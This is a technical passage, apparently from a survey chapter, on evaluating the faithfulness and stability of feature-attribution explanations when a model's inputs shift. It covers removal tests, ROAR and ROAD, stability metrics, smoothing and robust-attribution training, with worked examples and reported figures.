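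Adversarial training does not always improve attributions. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, measured the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed the same when an attacker slightly altered the image. Adversarial training raised this overlap from 40% to 69% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 60% to 40% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful outside images, because robust features there need not match patterns that people recognise.

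Another approach is to limit the slope directly by using a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, with a suitable training loss, the gradients of such networks point towards the nearest real example of another class. For a shifted input, though, that example may be far away and of little use for comparison.

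Adversarial training does not remove the problem far from the data, because a robust ReLU network still becomes linear far enough along every ray. Hein and colleagues tried a version that trains the network to have low confidence on noise. On CIFAR-10, it raised the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. After they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100, so the training helped much more within that range than outside it.

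## Testing faithfulness on shifted inputs

Most faithfulness tests remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes as much as the ranking implies. Like removal methods, these tests depend on how the model responds to inputs with features removed. If the inputs are also shifted, a test score can change even though the attributions are as faithful as before.

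### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of p on the full text, r when it sees only the top-ranked words, and q when we mask those words. Let b be its probability for the same class on a blank input, where the vector for every word is zero. Chrysostomou and Aletras use these versions of the two standard tests:

- Sufficiency is S = 1 − max(0, p − r). Its normalised form is (S − S₀)/(1 − S₀), where S₀ = 1 − max(0, p − b) is the sufficiency of the blank input.
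- Comprehensiveness is C = max(0, p − q). Its normalised form is C/(1 − S₀).

If the model is more confident on the full text than on any altered version, these simplify to (r − b)/(p − b) and (p − q)/(p − b). The denominator is how much more confident the model is on the full text than on a blank input. Sufficiency is the share of that difference that the top words produce alone, and comprehensiveness is the share lost without them. Higher is better for both, whereas lower was better for the unnormalised sufficiency in the section on replacements.

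In the car review, the classifier gave 0.90 to the full sentence and 0.50 without "unpredictable". If it gives 0.40 to a blank input, the comprehensiveness of "unpredictable" is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. A second classifier might give the same two probabilities but 0.20 to a blank input, and the score would then be 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. Deleting the word lowers the probability by 0.40 in both classifiers, so the scores differ only because of the blank input, which no user will submit.

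The starting confidence p matters just as much. The table shows made-up probabilities for an ordinary review and a shifted one. In both cases, the probability for a blank input is 0.50.

| | Full text | Without top words | Without random words | Comprehensiveness, top words | Comprehensiveness, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Shifted review | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

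Removing the top words lowers the probability by 0.15 for the ordinary review and only 0.07 for the shifted one, but the normalised score rises from 0.33 to 0.47 because the denominator shrinks from 0.45 to 0.15. The attribution would therefore seem to have got worse without normalisation and better with it. The score's margin over random words falls from 0.27 to 0.13, so the ranking distinguishes important words less well on the shifted review.

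### Reviews from other domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured faithfulness for the BERT models from the first section. They had trained one model on each of six sets of reviews: SST (single sentences about films), IMDB (full-length film reviews), Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own set and two of the others, and averaged the scores over four cut-offs (the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words).

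They compared five attribution methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLift, attention and scaled attention. Attention is the weight that the network places on each word when it combines information across the text. Scaled attention multiplies that weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it. As a control, they also scored a random ranking of the words.

They expected faithfulness to fall on the shifted reviews, but comprehensiveness was higher there than on the model's own domain in 41 of the 60 combinations of attribution method and shifted test set. It also rose for the random ranking on 10 of the 12 shifted sets. A random ranking contains no information about the model, so its score can only rise because the model responds differently to damaged text or because the texts differ. The pattern for sufficiency was less clear. It rose in 21 of the 60 combinations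 for the attribution methods and on 4 of the 12 sets for the random ranking.

The results for the model trained on Yelp show why the control is necessary:

| Test set | Sufficiency: random | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
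| IMDB | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

On SST, integrated gradients loses its margin over a random ranking even though its sufficiency improves from 0.25 to 0.41, because the random ranking's sufficiency rises from 0.23 to 0.41. On IMDB, the sufficiency of integrated gradients falls to 0.22, but its margin grows from 0.02 to 0.04.

This is strong evidence that the raw scores are misleading, but weak evidence that integrated gradients became less faithful on SST. The margin was only 0.02 initially, and rounding could account for much of that. The comprehensiveness margin on SST rose slightly instead, from 0.04 to 0.05.

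Scaled attention beat the random ranking and the other four methods on both tests in all 18 combinations of training and test set. Its sufficiency margin was only 0.04 on SST, down from 0.09 on Yelp, but for the model trained on SST and tested on Yelp, the margin widened from 0.13 to 0.24. Some of the other methods failed to beat the random ranking. When the model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for the random ranking, 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention.

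Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on shifted text only if it beats the random ranking, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. The recommendation is sound, but comparing margins across datasets needs some care, because a random score of 0.41 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.23. The random score can also change with text length, even if both kinds of text are equally similar to the model's training data. Masking half the words in a single sentence may leave only a few, while masking half of a long film review still leaves several sentences' worth.

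### Insertion and deletion on photographs

For images, researchers usually plot the probability of the predicted class as they add or remove regions in order of importance. Let x⁺(t) be the image with only the top-ranked share t of its regions visible, and x⁻(t) the image with that share removed. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

- Insertion = ∫₀¹ p(x⁺(t)) dt, where higher is better.
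- Deletion = ∫₀¹ p(x⁻(t)) dt, where lower is better.

The insertion curve ends at the model's confidence in the intact image, and the deletion curve starts there. If a shift lowers every probability on both curves by a quarter, both scores fall by a quarter. The attribution then looks worse on insertion and better on deletion, although its ranking of the regions hasn't changed.

Gupta and colleagues report this combination of changes for their bird classifier. The table compares their own method, described below, with an earlier one. The earlier method maps the statistical dependence between each region and the output, then searches for a small set of regions that supports the prediction. Both methods divide the photographs into the same patches, which follow visible edges.

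| Photographs | Insertion, earlier method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, earlier method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (training domain) | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
| NABirds (related) | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
| Non-animal objects (complementary) | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| CUB with noise or distortion (transformed) | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |

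Gupta and colleagues conclude that existing methods degrade severely under shift. The earlier method's insertion scores support this, falling from 0.73 to 0.52 on the related birds and to 0.31 on the objects. But its deletion scores improved on all three shifted sets. Lower overall confidence could cause both changes.

By a rough calculation, a general loss of confidence could account for nearly all of the change in scores on the related birds. Insertion is 28% lower on NABirds than on CUB. If every probability had fallen by 28%, deletion would have fallen from 0.027 to about 0.020, and it fell to 0.017. For the objects, the same calculation gives a deletion score of about 0.012, less than half the reported 0.026. The rankings may really have been worse there, or the classifier may give some bird species a small probability however much of a sweet pepper we cover.

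To find out, we would need the classifier's starting confidence on each set and the scores for a random ordering of the same regions. The results tables include neither, but we can work out part of the second. Deleting regions in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order, as long as both tests use the same replacement. Random orderings therefore have equal insertion and deletion scores on average, so insertion minus deletion averages zero.

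*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its main measure. For the earlier method in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the difference is 0.70 on CUB, 0.51 on NABirds and 0.29 on the objects. If the replacements were the same, the method beat random orderings even on sweet peppers. But the difference still shrinks when confidence falls, so we cannot use it to measure how much faithfulness fell.

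*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also repeats its tests with a second kind of replacement and measures the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Measuring this size avoids the use of areas under curves, but the result still depends on the model's starting confidence, because a small change to almost any region can alter the prediction when the top class is only slightly ahead.

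How the image is divided can matter almost as much as the kind of shift. On the non-animal objects, the earlier method's insertion score was 0.13 with a square grid and 0.32 with one of the edge-following partitions. This gap is nearly as large as the one between related birds and unrelated objects, and starting confidence cannot explain it because the classifier and images were the same.

### Adding uncertainty to the search

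Gupta and colleagues' method builds up the set of important regions one at a time. At each step, it adds the region that most increases a weighted sum of four quantities. Three come from the earlier method: how different the chosen regions are from each other, how well their features match the class, and how much they contribute together. The fourth is a new confidence term, which they calculate as follows:

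1. Add random noise to the network's weights. A weight θ becomes θ + ασu(x)ε, where α sets the overall amount of noise, σ is the spread of the weights in that layer, and ε is a random number. The factor u(x) grows as the input's features move away from the training average.
2. Measure how large the gradients of the output are at each layer, and average them over several rounds of noise.
3. Calculate how unusual these gradient sizes are compared with those for training images.
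4. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1 within each batch of inputs, and subtract it from 1.

The search therefore favors regions on which the network behaves much as it does on training images. The confidence scores are relative because they are rescaled within each batch. The least unusual input gets 1 and the most unusual gets 0, even if all the inputs are fragments of peppers.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs is more informative than comparing one method across datasets, because both methods start from the same predictions. With the partition in the table, the new method improved insertion by 2% on the training domain, 6% on related birds and 12% on unrelated objects, while deletion improved slightly or stayed the same. With another partition, it improved insertion by 14% on related birds, but deletion on CUB got worse, from 0.024 to 0.029.

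The results for object detection are less convincing. Gupta and colleagues applied the method to GroundingDINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt, and compared it with an earlier search method on four datasets and two partitions. Insertion improved in all eight comparisons, but deletion got worse in seven. On CIFAR-100, which served as the related data, insertion rose from 0.069 to 0.131 with one partition, but deletion also rose, from 0.032 to 0.094, so the difference between them stayed at 0.037. The new method scored higher on insertion minus deletion only on the transformed images.

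Better insertion scores with worse deletion scores can reflect a real property of an explanation. If a dog's head and body are each enough for the detector, highlighting the head gives a good insertion score, but removing it leaves the body, so the probability stays high and the deletion score is poor. The new method may be finding regions that are sufficient for detection but not necessary. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave it for future work.

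### Retraining after removal

Tests that use the original model cannot separate the effect of lost information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this by retraining. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works like this:

1. Train a classifier and compute attributions for every training and test image.
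2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.7% of unmodified ImageNet test images. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. More than four-fifths of the drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was lost.

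In ROAR tests on three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient method did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of each image, did far better.

The test measures something other than faithfulness, as an artificial example in the same paper shows. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features that shared a source of noise, four of which contained information about the label. They removed the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while in ROAR it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR.

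But replacing a feature in a linear model changes the prediction only if the feature has a non-zero coefficient, so the original model was using the "uninformative" features, presumably to cancel the shared noise. Similarly, a model that predicts the weight of flour from the weights of a full bowl and the same bowl empty has to subtract the empty bowl's weight. A faithful explanation has to include the empty bowl's weight, even though you can't predict the flour's weight from it alone.

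Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference is reasonable when the new model learns from similar data, but it can fail completely under shift.

The earlier model f = x₁ was trained on data where x₁, x₂ and the outcome are always equal. Suppose that in the new data x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the outcome equals x₂. The model still uses x₁, so it is right only half the time, and a faithful attribution ranks x₁ first. If we remove x₁ and retrain on the new data, the new model learns to use x₂ and gets everything right, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible ROAR result. An attribution that wrongly ranks x₂ first gets the best possible result, because x₂ is the feature f should have used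 and no model can beat 50% accuracy without it.

Retraining on the old data doesn't help either. Whichever feature we remove, the new model can use the other one, so both rankings get the same score. Chrysostomou and Aletras left out retraining for a related reason: they wanted to test models on reviews the models had not been trained for.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a reverse version in which researchers train a new model on only the features that an explanation selects. Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran such a test. For the Yelp model on SST, scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods. But a new classifier trained on Yelp with only the words that scaled attention selected had the lowest F1 score on SST, 59.3, compared with 69.8 for plain attention. So the words that most affected the original model's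 confidence were not the best words for training a new model.

### Later tests that avoid unfamiliar inputs

Retraining also creates a leak, because the locations of the removed pixels can reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution selects the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained model can use the hole to find the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution gets a bad score. To measure this effect, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed pixels, with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

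Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

The new replacement for removed pixels made the tests much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and separately by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed replacement colour and about 0.6 with the new replacement. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Evaluating one method then took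 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

For shifted images, ROAD has two advantages over ROAR. It can test the original model, and it fills in removed pixels using the image itself, so it needs no generator trained on the old data. However, agreement between two tests does not guarantee that either is right.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD results can improve even when an attribution map has not become more informative. They blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. A standard blur still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

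This is probably because pixels chosen using a blurred map are removed in clumps, and losing a clump destroys more of an image than losing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, using no information about the model, and then retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle.

A random-ranking control has to remove areas of the same size and shape as those the attribution removes. Hooker and colleagues compared the methods they tested with removing scattered random pixels. They noted that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of these two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of what they remove.

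*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep the altered inputs within the range the model has learned to handle. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their features removed, up to a limit β. During the test, it removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, again no more than β of the whole input. With 196 image patches and β = 0.1, for example, it never removes more than 19 patches, even if the explanation highlights 50. The random masks used in fine-tuning are the same for every attribution method, so the fine-tuned model gets no information about the explanations.

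Zheng and colleagues also found a good way to check these tests. They added increasing amounts of noise to an existing explanation, so they knew that the noisier versions should rank lower. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, they removed the top-ranked pixels first and compared each test's ranking with the correct one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one, the ordinary removal test scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60. The first two almost always ranked the noisier explanations higher. On sensor readings used to detect boiler faults, with the lowest-ranked readings removed first, F-Fidelity scored 0.86, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary test and 0.36 for ROAR. On SST-2 sentences, the ordinary test already ranked the explanations correctly overall, which left little to improve.

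These results show that F-Fidelity can detect a spoiled explanation, which is easier than choosing between two methods. Zheng and colleagues' experiments also don't compare scores across a shift. Fine-tuning on damaged bird photographs does not prepare a model for damaged peppers, as we saw with masked training and the word "sluggish". The fine-tuned copy can also respond differently from the original to a shifted input, even if the two agree on ordinary photographs.

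*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses another source of unfairness, in tests of the language models behind chatbots. Some newer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order, so two attribution methods can destroy different amounts of information simply because one spreads its scores more widely. The paper normalises for this expected loss of information, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but does not by itself make a shifted text comparable with an ordinary one.

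### What a sound comparison needs

To find out whether attributions become less faithful under shift, researchers have to test the same model on shifted and unshifted inputs. For each dataset, they should report the model's confidence on intact and blank inputs, and the score of a random ranking that removes areas or words in a similar pattern. They can then compare how much the attributions outperform the random ranking on each dataset, instead of comparing raw scores.

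It would also help to compare shifted reviews with ordinary reviews of similar length and confidence. If the model gives most shifted reviews about 65% confidence, the ordinary reviews should also be at about 65%. This removes the effect of starting confidence, while the random ranking shows whether the model still responds differently when parts of the input are replaced. With margins as small as 0.02, the comparison also needs error bars from several training runs. If the conclusion changes with the replacement value, the test is inconclusive.

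Even a careful removal test only checks an attribution against the model's responses to altered inputs. A stronger check uses models whose computation is known. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a partial version of this, in which one component selects some of the words and a second predicts from those words alone, so we know the second component did not use the others. On 9 of 12 shifted test sets, the F1 score of one such system did not differ significantly from that of a similar model that read the full text. However, the version trained on SST selected 57% of the words on its own domain, and we don't know how it used them. The approach also can't explain a model that is already in use.

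Researchers can check a faithfulness test on a hand-written model whose correct attributions are known, such as a classifier that adds up fixed weights for the words on a list. They can give the test the correct attribution, a plausible but false one and a random one, and see whether it scores the correct one highest on both film and car reviews. But passing would be only a minimum requirement, because deleting a word changes this classifier's score by exactly that word's weight, whereas a neural network can also react unpredictably to strange text.

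Testing a network trained with a planted cue comes closer to real conditions. Suppose we add a coloured dot to half the bird photographs and label every photograph with a dot "sparrow", whatever the bird. The training data includes photographs with and without dots, so neither is unusual for the network. We can then add and remove the dot on pictures from another continent to see whether the prediction still depends on it. If it does, an attribution that highlights only the beak is unfaithful. This tests only one known influence on the prediction, but it doesn't require retraining the network on the new pictures or covering any part of the bird.

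## Stability of explanations when the inputs shift

When a model's inputs shift, we can compute new explanations and check how much they resemble the explanations of ordinary inputs. We can also keep an old explanation, such as a simple formula that imitates the model, and check whether it still matches the model's predictions.

The flat-price model gives floor area a weight of €3,000 per square metre for every home, so new explanations use the same weight and the old one still fits. If another model gives floor area less weight outside the city, a faithful explanation of a farmhouse's price must differ from that of a city flat's price, and the old explanation no longer fits.

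### Measuring how much an explanation changes

Two common measures use only the order of the features. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, looks at every pair of features. If two explanations put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

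Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If an explanation ranks five words as A, B, C, D, E and the order changes to B, A, C, E, D, two of the ten pairs are reversed, so tau is 0.6, but the top two words are the same. If the order instead changes to A, C, B, D, E, tau is higher, at 0.8, but the top-two overlap falls to 50%.

The two measures can differ much more for images, where most pixels hardly matter. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) slightly altered images to change their attributions but not the predictions. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the top 100 pixels overlapped by 72%, but tau was only 0.31. For an ordinary flower classifier, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped by 8%, but tau was 0.50. The order of the many unimportant pixels probably had a large influence on tau.

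Neither measure accounts for how much the input changed. An early stability measure, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, therefore divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model behaves the same way on all those inputs. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does. If e is the explanation of x and e′ that of a nearby input x′, their relative stability is the largest value of

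‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(D, ε)

where the division by e is feature by feature and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. There are three versions of D:

- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input, ‖(x − x′)/x‖.
- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the network's internal activity.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the logits.

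Higher values mean less stable explanations, despite the metrics' names. Percentage changes let Agarwal and colleagues compare methods whose scores have different scales, but they also give unimportant features a lot of influence. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change, while one that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 counts as a 50% change. A score of exactly zero makes the formula undefined unless we adjust the formula.

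Agarwal and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including random scores as a control, on data about loans, bail and incomes. They took 100 test cases from each dataset and made 50 slightly noisy copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies, did best on the measures that account for the model's behaviour. The tests made only tiny changes to ordinary cases, so SmoothGrad's lead may not hold on shifted ones.

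### When a faithful explanation has to change

A constant explanation is perfectly stable on all these measures, while a faithful one can score very badly. Suppose a model returns x₁ when x₃ is below 1, and x₂ otherwise. It predicts 5 at both (5, 5, 0.99) and (5, 5, 1.01). The plain gradient is (1, 0, 0) at the first point and (0, 1, 0) at the second, which correctly describes what the model does at each.

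The two explanations are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio is about 71. This ratio grows without limit as the two points approach the threshold. Relative output stability doesn't help, because the outputs are identical and D is zero. Relative representation stability can help if the network uses different internal units on the two sides of the threshold, since D is then large.

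*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites another definition, which covers only minor variations in unimportant features. This definition doesn't solve the problem either. The gradient with respect to x₃ is zero at both points, so x₃ looks unimportant, yet it determines which of the other features the model uses.

If x₃ was below 1 throughout the training data, x₁ is the top feature in every unshifted case. After a shift to cases with x₃ above 1, a faithful explanation has x₂ as its top feature, so its top-1 overlap with the old explanations is zero. An explanation with 100% overlap would not reflect the change.

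Instability can still be evidence against an explanation. Suppose a model's output rises by 3 for each unit of some feature at two neighbouring inputs, but an explanation gives the slope as 3 at one input and 5 at the other. The true slope is the same at both inputs, so the two scores can't both be right. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive to small changes in the input than the model is, it must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because an explanation that gave 5 at both inputs would be stable but wrong.

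*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that faithful interpretations from different methods should have some findings in common. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation that changes when the model's behaviour doesn't. But different methods can share a mistake. For example, methods that use a black baseline can all give a blackbird's feathers a score of zero.

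### Comparing explanations across a shift

To test stability by comparing attribution maps of ordinary bird photographs with maps of shifted ones, we also need to know how much the maps of two ordinary photographs overlap. If the photographs show different scenes, their maps will overlap little even without a shift, because the birds are in different places. Suppose each map has 49 cells and we compare the ten with the highest attributions. Two unrelated maps share about two of those ten cells on average, an overlap of about 20%. An overlap of 25% between the maps of ordinary and shifted photographs could therefore be due to the different scenes alone.

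Transformed data allow a better comparison, because we can explain the same photograph with and without added noise. If we rotate the photograph, we have to rotate its attribution map back before comparing. Related and complementary data offer no such pairs, because a photograph from another continent has no ordinary version, and neither does a photograph of a sweet pepper given to a bird classifier. For these data, we can instead make the same small changes to shifted and ordinary photographs and compare how much the explanations change within each group. High stability on the shifted group is only weakly reassuring, since a ReLU network's logit gradients are constant far enough from the data.

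Stability measures often leave out altered copies that change the predicted class, which can bias comparisons between ordinary and shifted inputs. Suppose 90% of the altered copies of ordinary photographs keep their predicted class, but only 30% of the copies of shifted photographs do. The stability score for the shifted group then comes mostly from photographs whose predicted class was hard to change. Researchers should report how many copies they left out of each group.

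Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-Driven Explanations Robust Against Out-of-Distribution Data?*, report that a model can predict correctly on shifted inputs and still give unreliable explanations. However, as in the earlier example of the dog on a sofa, an attribution map that moves to the background may still be faithful.

### Sampling noise and training seeds

Explanations of the same input can also differ because the method samples at random or because someone retrained the model. To measure how much each contributes, we can train several models that differ only in their seed and explain each model's prediction for that input several times. The table shows made-up LIME scores for one word in a shifted review.

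| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Seed B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Seed C | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The total variance of the nine scores is the average variance within each model plus the variance of the three model averages. Differences between models account for about 98% of the total. Giving LIME more samples would bring each row closer to its average but would leave the averages as far apart as before.

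Sampling noise can be large. *Is your explanation stable* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME producing different maps for the same photograph. The paper's method, MeTFA, computes attributions for many noisy copies of an input and tests whether each feature's median score is above a chosen threshold. If a feature's median were at or below the threshold, each copy's score would have at most a ½ chance of exceeding the threshold, and the chance that at least nine out of ten would do so is at most 11/1,024, or about 1%. So if at least nine do, we can be fairly confident that the median is above the threshold. With thousands of pixels, though, some will pass a test like this by chance.

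Gan and colleagues also average the attribution scores that fall within a confidence interval for the median, which gives a smoother map. They report that this only slightly affects the usual faithfulness scores and significantly improves "robust" versions, which also use noisy copies of the input. The smoothed map has an advantage on these because it comes from explanations of such copies. The method explains only one network at a time, so a feature that passes the test for a network trained with one seed may fail it for a network trained with another.

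Differences between seeds are not necessarily errors, as we saw with the models f = x₁ and k = 11x₁ − 10x₂. Hooker and Mentch's networks differed more in their predictions away from the data, and their explanations may have differed more too. But predictions and slopes can vary by different amounts, so we have to measure the explanations separately.

Suppose the average tau between explanations from different seeds is 0.8 on ordinary reviews and 0.4 on shifted ones, while repeated runs on a single model give 0.95 on both. Sampling noise cannot explain the drop, so the explanations of shifted reviews must depend more on parts of the model that the training data did not determine. This would be a useful warning for anyone using the explanations to learn about the data, even if each explanation is faithful to its own model.

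### The cost of smoothing

Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input makes it more stable, but it can also make it less faithful. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x₃ in the threshold model. At x₃ = 0.95, about 31% of the noisy copies are above 1, so the average gradient is (0.69, 0.31, 0). At x₃ = 1.05, it is (0.31, 0.69, 0). The distance between the two explanations falls from 1.41 to 0.54. But the model doesn't use x₂ at x₃ = 0.95, so its score of 0.31 there is wrong.

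*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) studies the same trade-off for training seeds. Smoothing makes gradient maps depend less on the randomness of training but reduces their fidelity to the unsmoothed maps. The paper recommends prioritising fidelity when debugging misclassifications and stability when looking for new phenomena. This is sensible, because an engineer who wants to know why a classifier mistook a sparrow for a thrush needs an explanation of that particular classifier, whereas a biologist may be more interested in what many classifiers have in common.

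Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model gives robust explanations without extra effort. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel, which in effect averages it over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. This can make the explanations less faithful because the original model still makes the predictions, as with Dombrowski and colleagues' smoothed network.

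### Training models to have stable attributions

Changing the model itself avoids this mismatch. Chen, Wu and colleagues train a network to minimise

E[ℓ(x, y) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

Here ℓ is the usual loss on an image x with label y, x′ ranges over slightly altered copies of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. IG stands for integrated gradients, which here start at the original image instead of a black one and attribute the change in loss between x and x′ to the pixels. The norm ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of the scores.

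Suppose two pixels get scores of +5 and −5. The scores cancel out, so the loss is the same for both images, but their absolute values sum to 10. Ordinary adversarial training limits only the change in the loss, so it would not penalize this pair. Chen and colleagues prove that, in single-layer networks, ordinary adversarial training is equivalent to training that limits the sum of the absolute values.

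They also tried combining adversarial training with this penalty, and the table compares this with the other two kinds of training. Overlap is the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked after an attack on the attributions, measured only on images the network classified correctly.

| Images | Accuracy: ordinary | Adversarial | Combined | Overlap: ordinary | Adversarial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
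| Digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Clothes | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

The gain in stability is large. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, although it exceeds five percentage points for clothes and four for flowers. They also write that their models' attributions were consistently more stable than those of adversarially trained models. This is true of top-k overlap, but their version without adversarial training had a slightly lower tau than the adversarially trained models on clothes and flowers.

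Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution need not be correct. Their comparisons measure how much the attributions change, not how well they describe the trained network. The researchers altered ordinary test images only slightly, so we cannot tell whether the attributions would also be stable on related or complementary data.

Adversarial training alone does not always help, as we saw with the images of house numbers. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), attackers tried to change the top eight features in three tabular datasets. Adversarial training lowered the share of those features that stayed in the top eight from 88% to 68% on income data and from 83% to 80% on bank data. On COMPAS, the share stayed at 84%. One version of the paper's training method raised the shares to 98%, 100% and 91%, respectively.

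More recent evidence suggests that training that shapes a model's explanations can improve the model while making the explanations less faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs whose backgrounds were strongly correlated with the labels. In one setting, a sufficiency-based objective improved accuracy on a randomised test set and moved the attributions towards the foreground, but a fidelity score fell for all six attribution methods tested. Results varied a lot between architectures and explanation methods, so this doesn't establish a general trade-off. The fidelity score also depends on replacing parts of the image with average values, and training may have changed how the network responds to images altered in this way.

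### Surrogates that remain accurate after a shift

The explanations that people reuse on new cases are often surrogates. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of inputs on which it predicts the same class as the model. In their example, the model predicts 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, but the surrogate predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. If the two features are perfectly correlated, the surrogate has a fidelity of 100% even though it uses the wrong feature.

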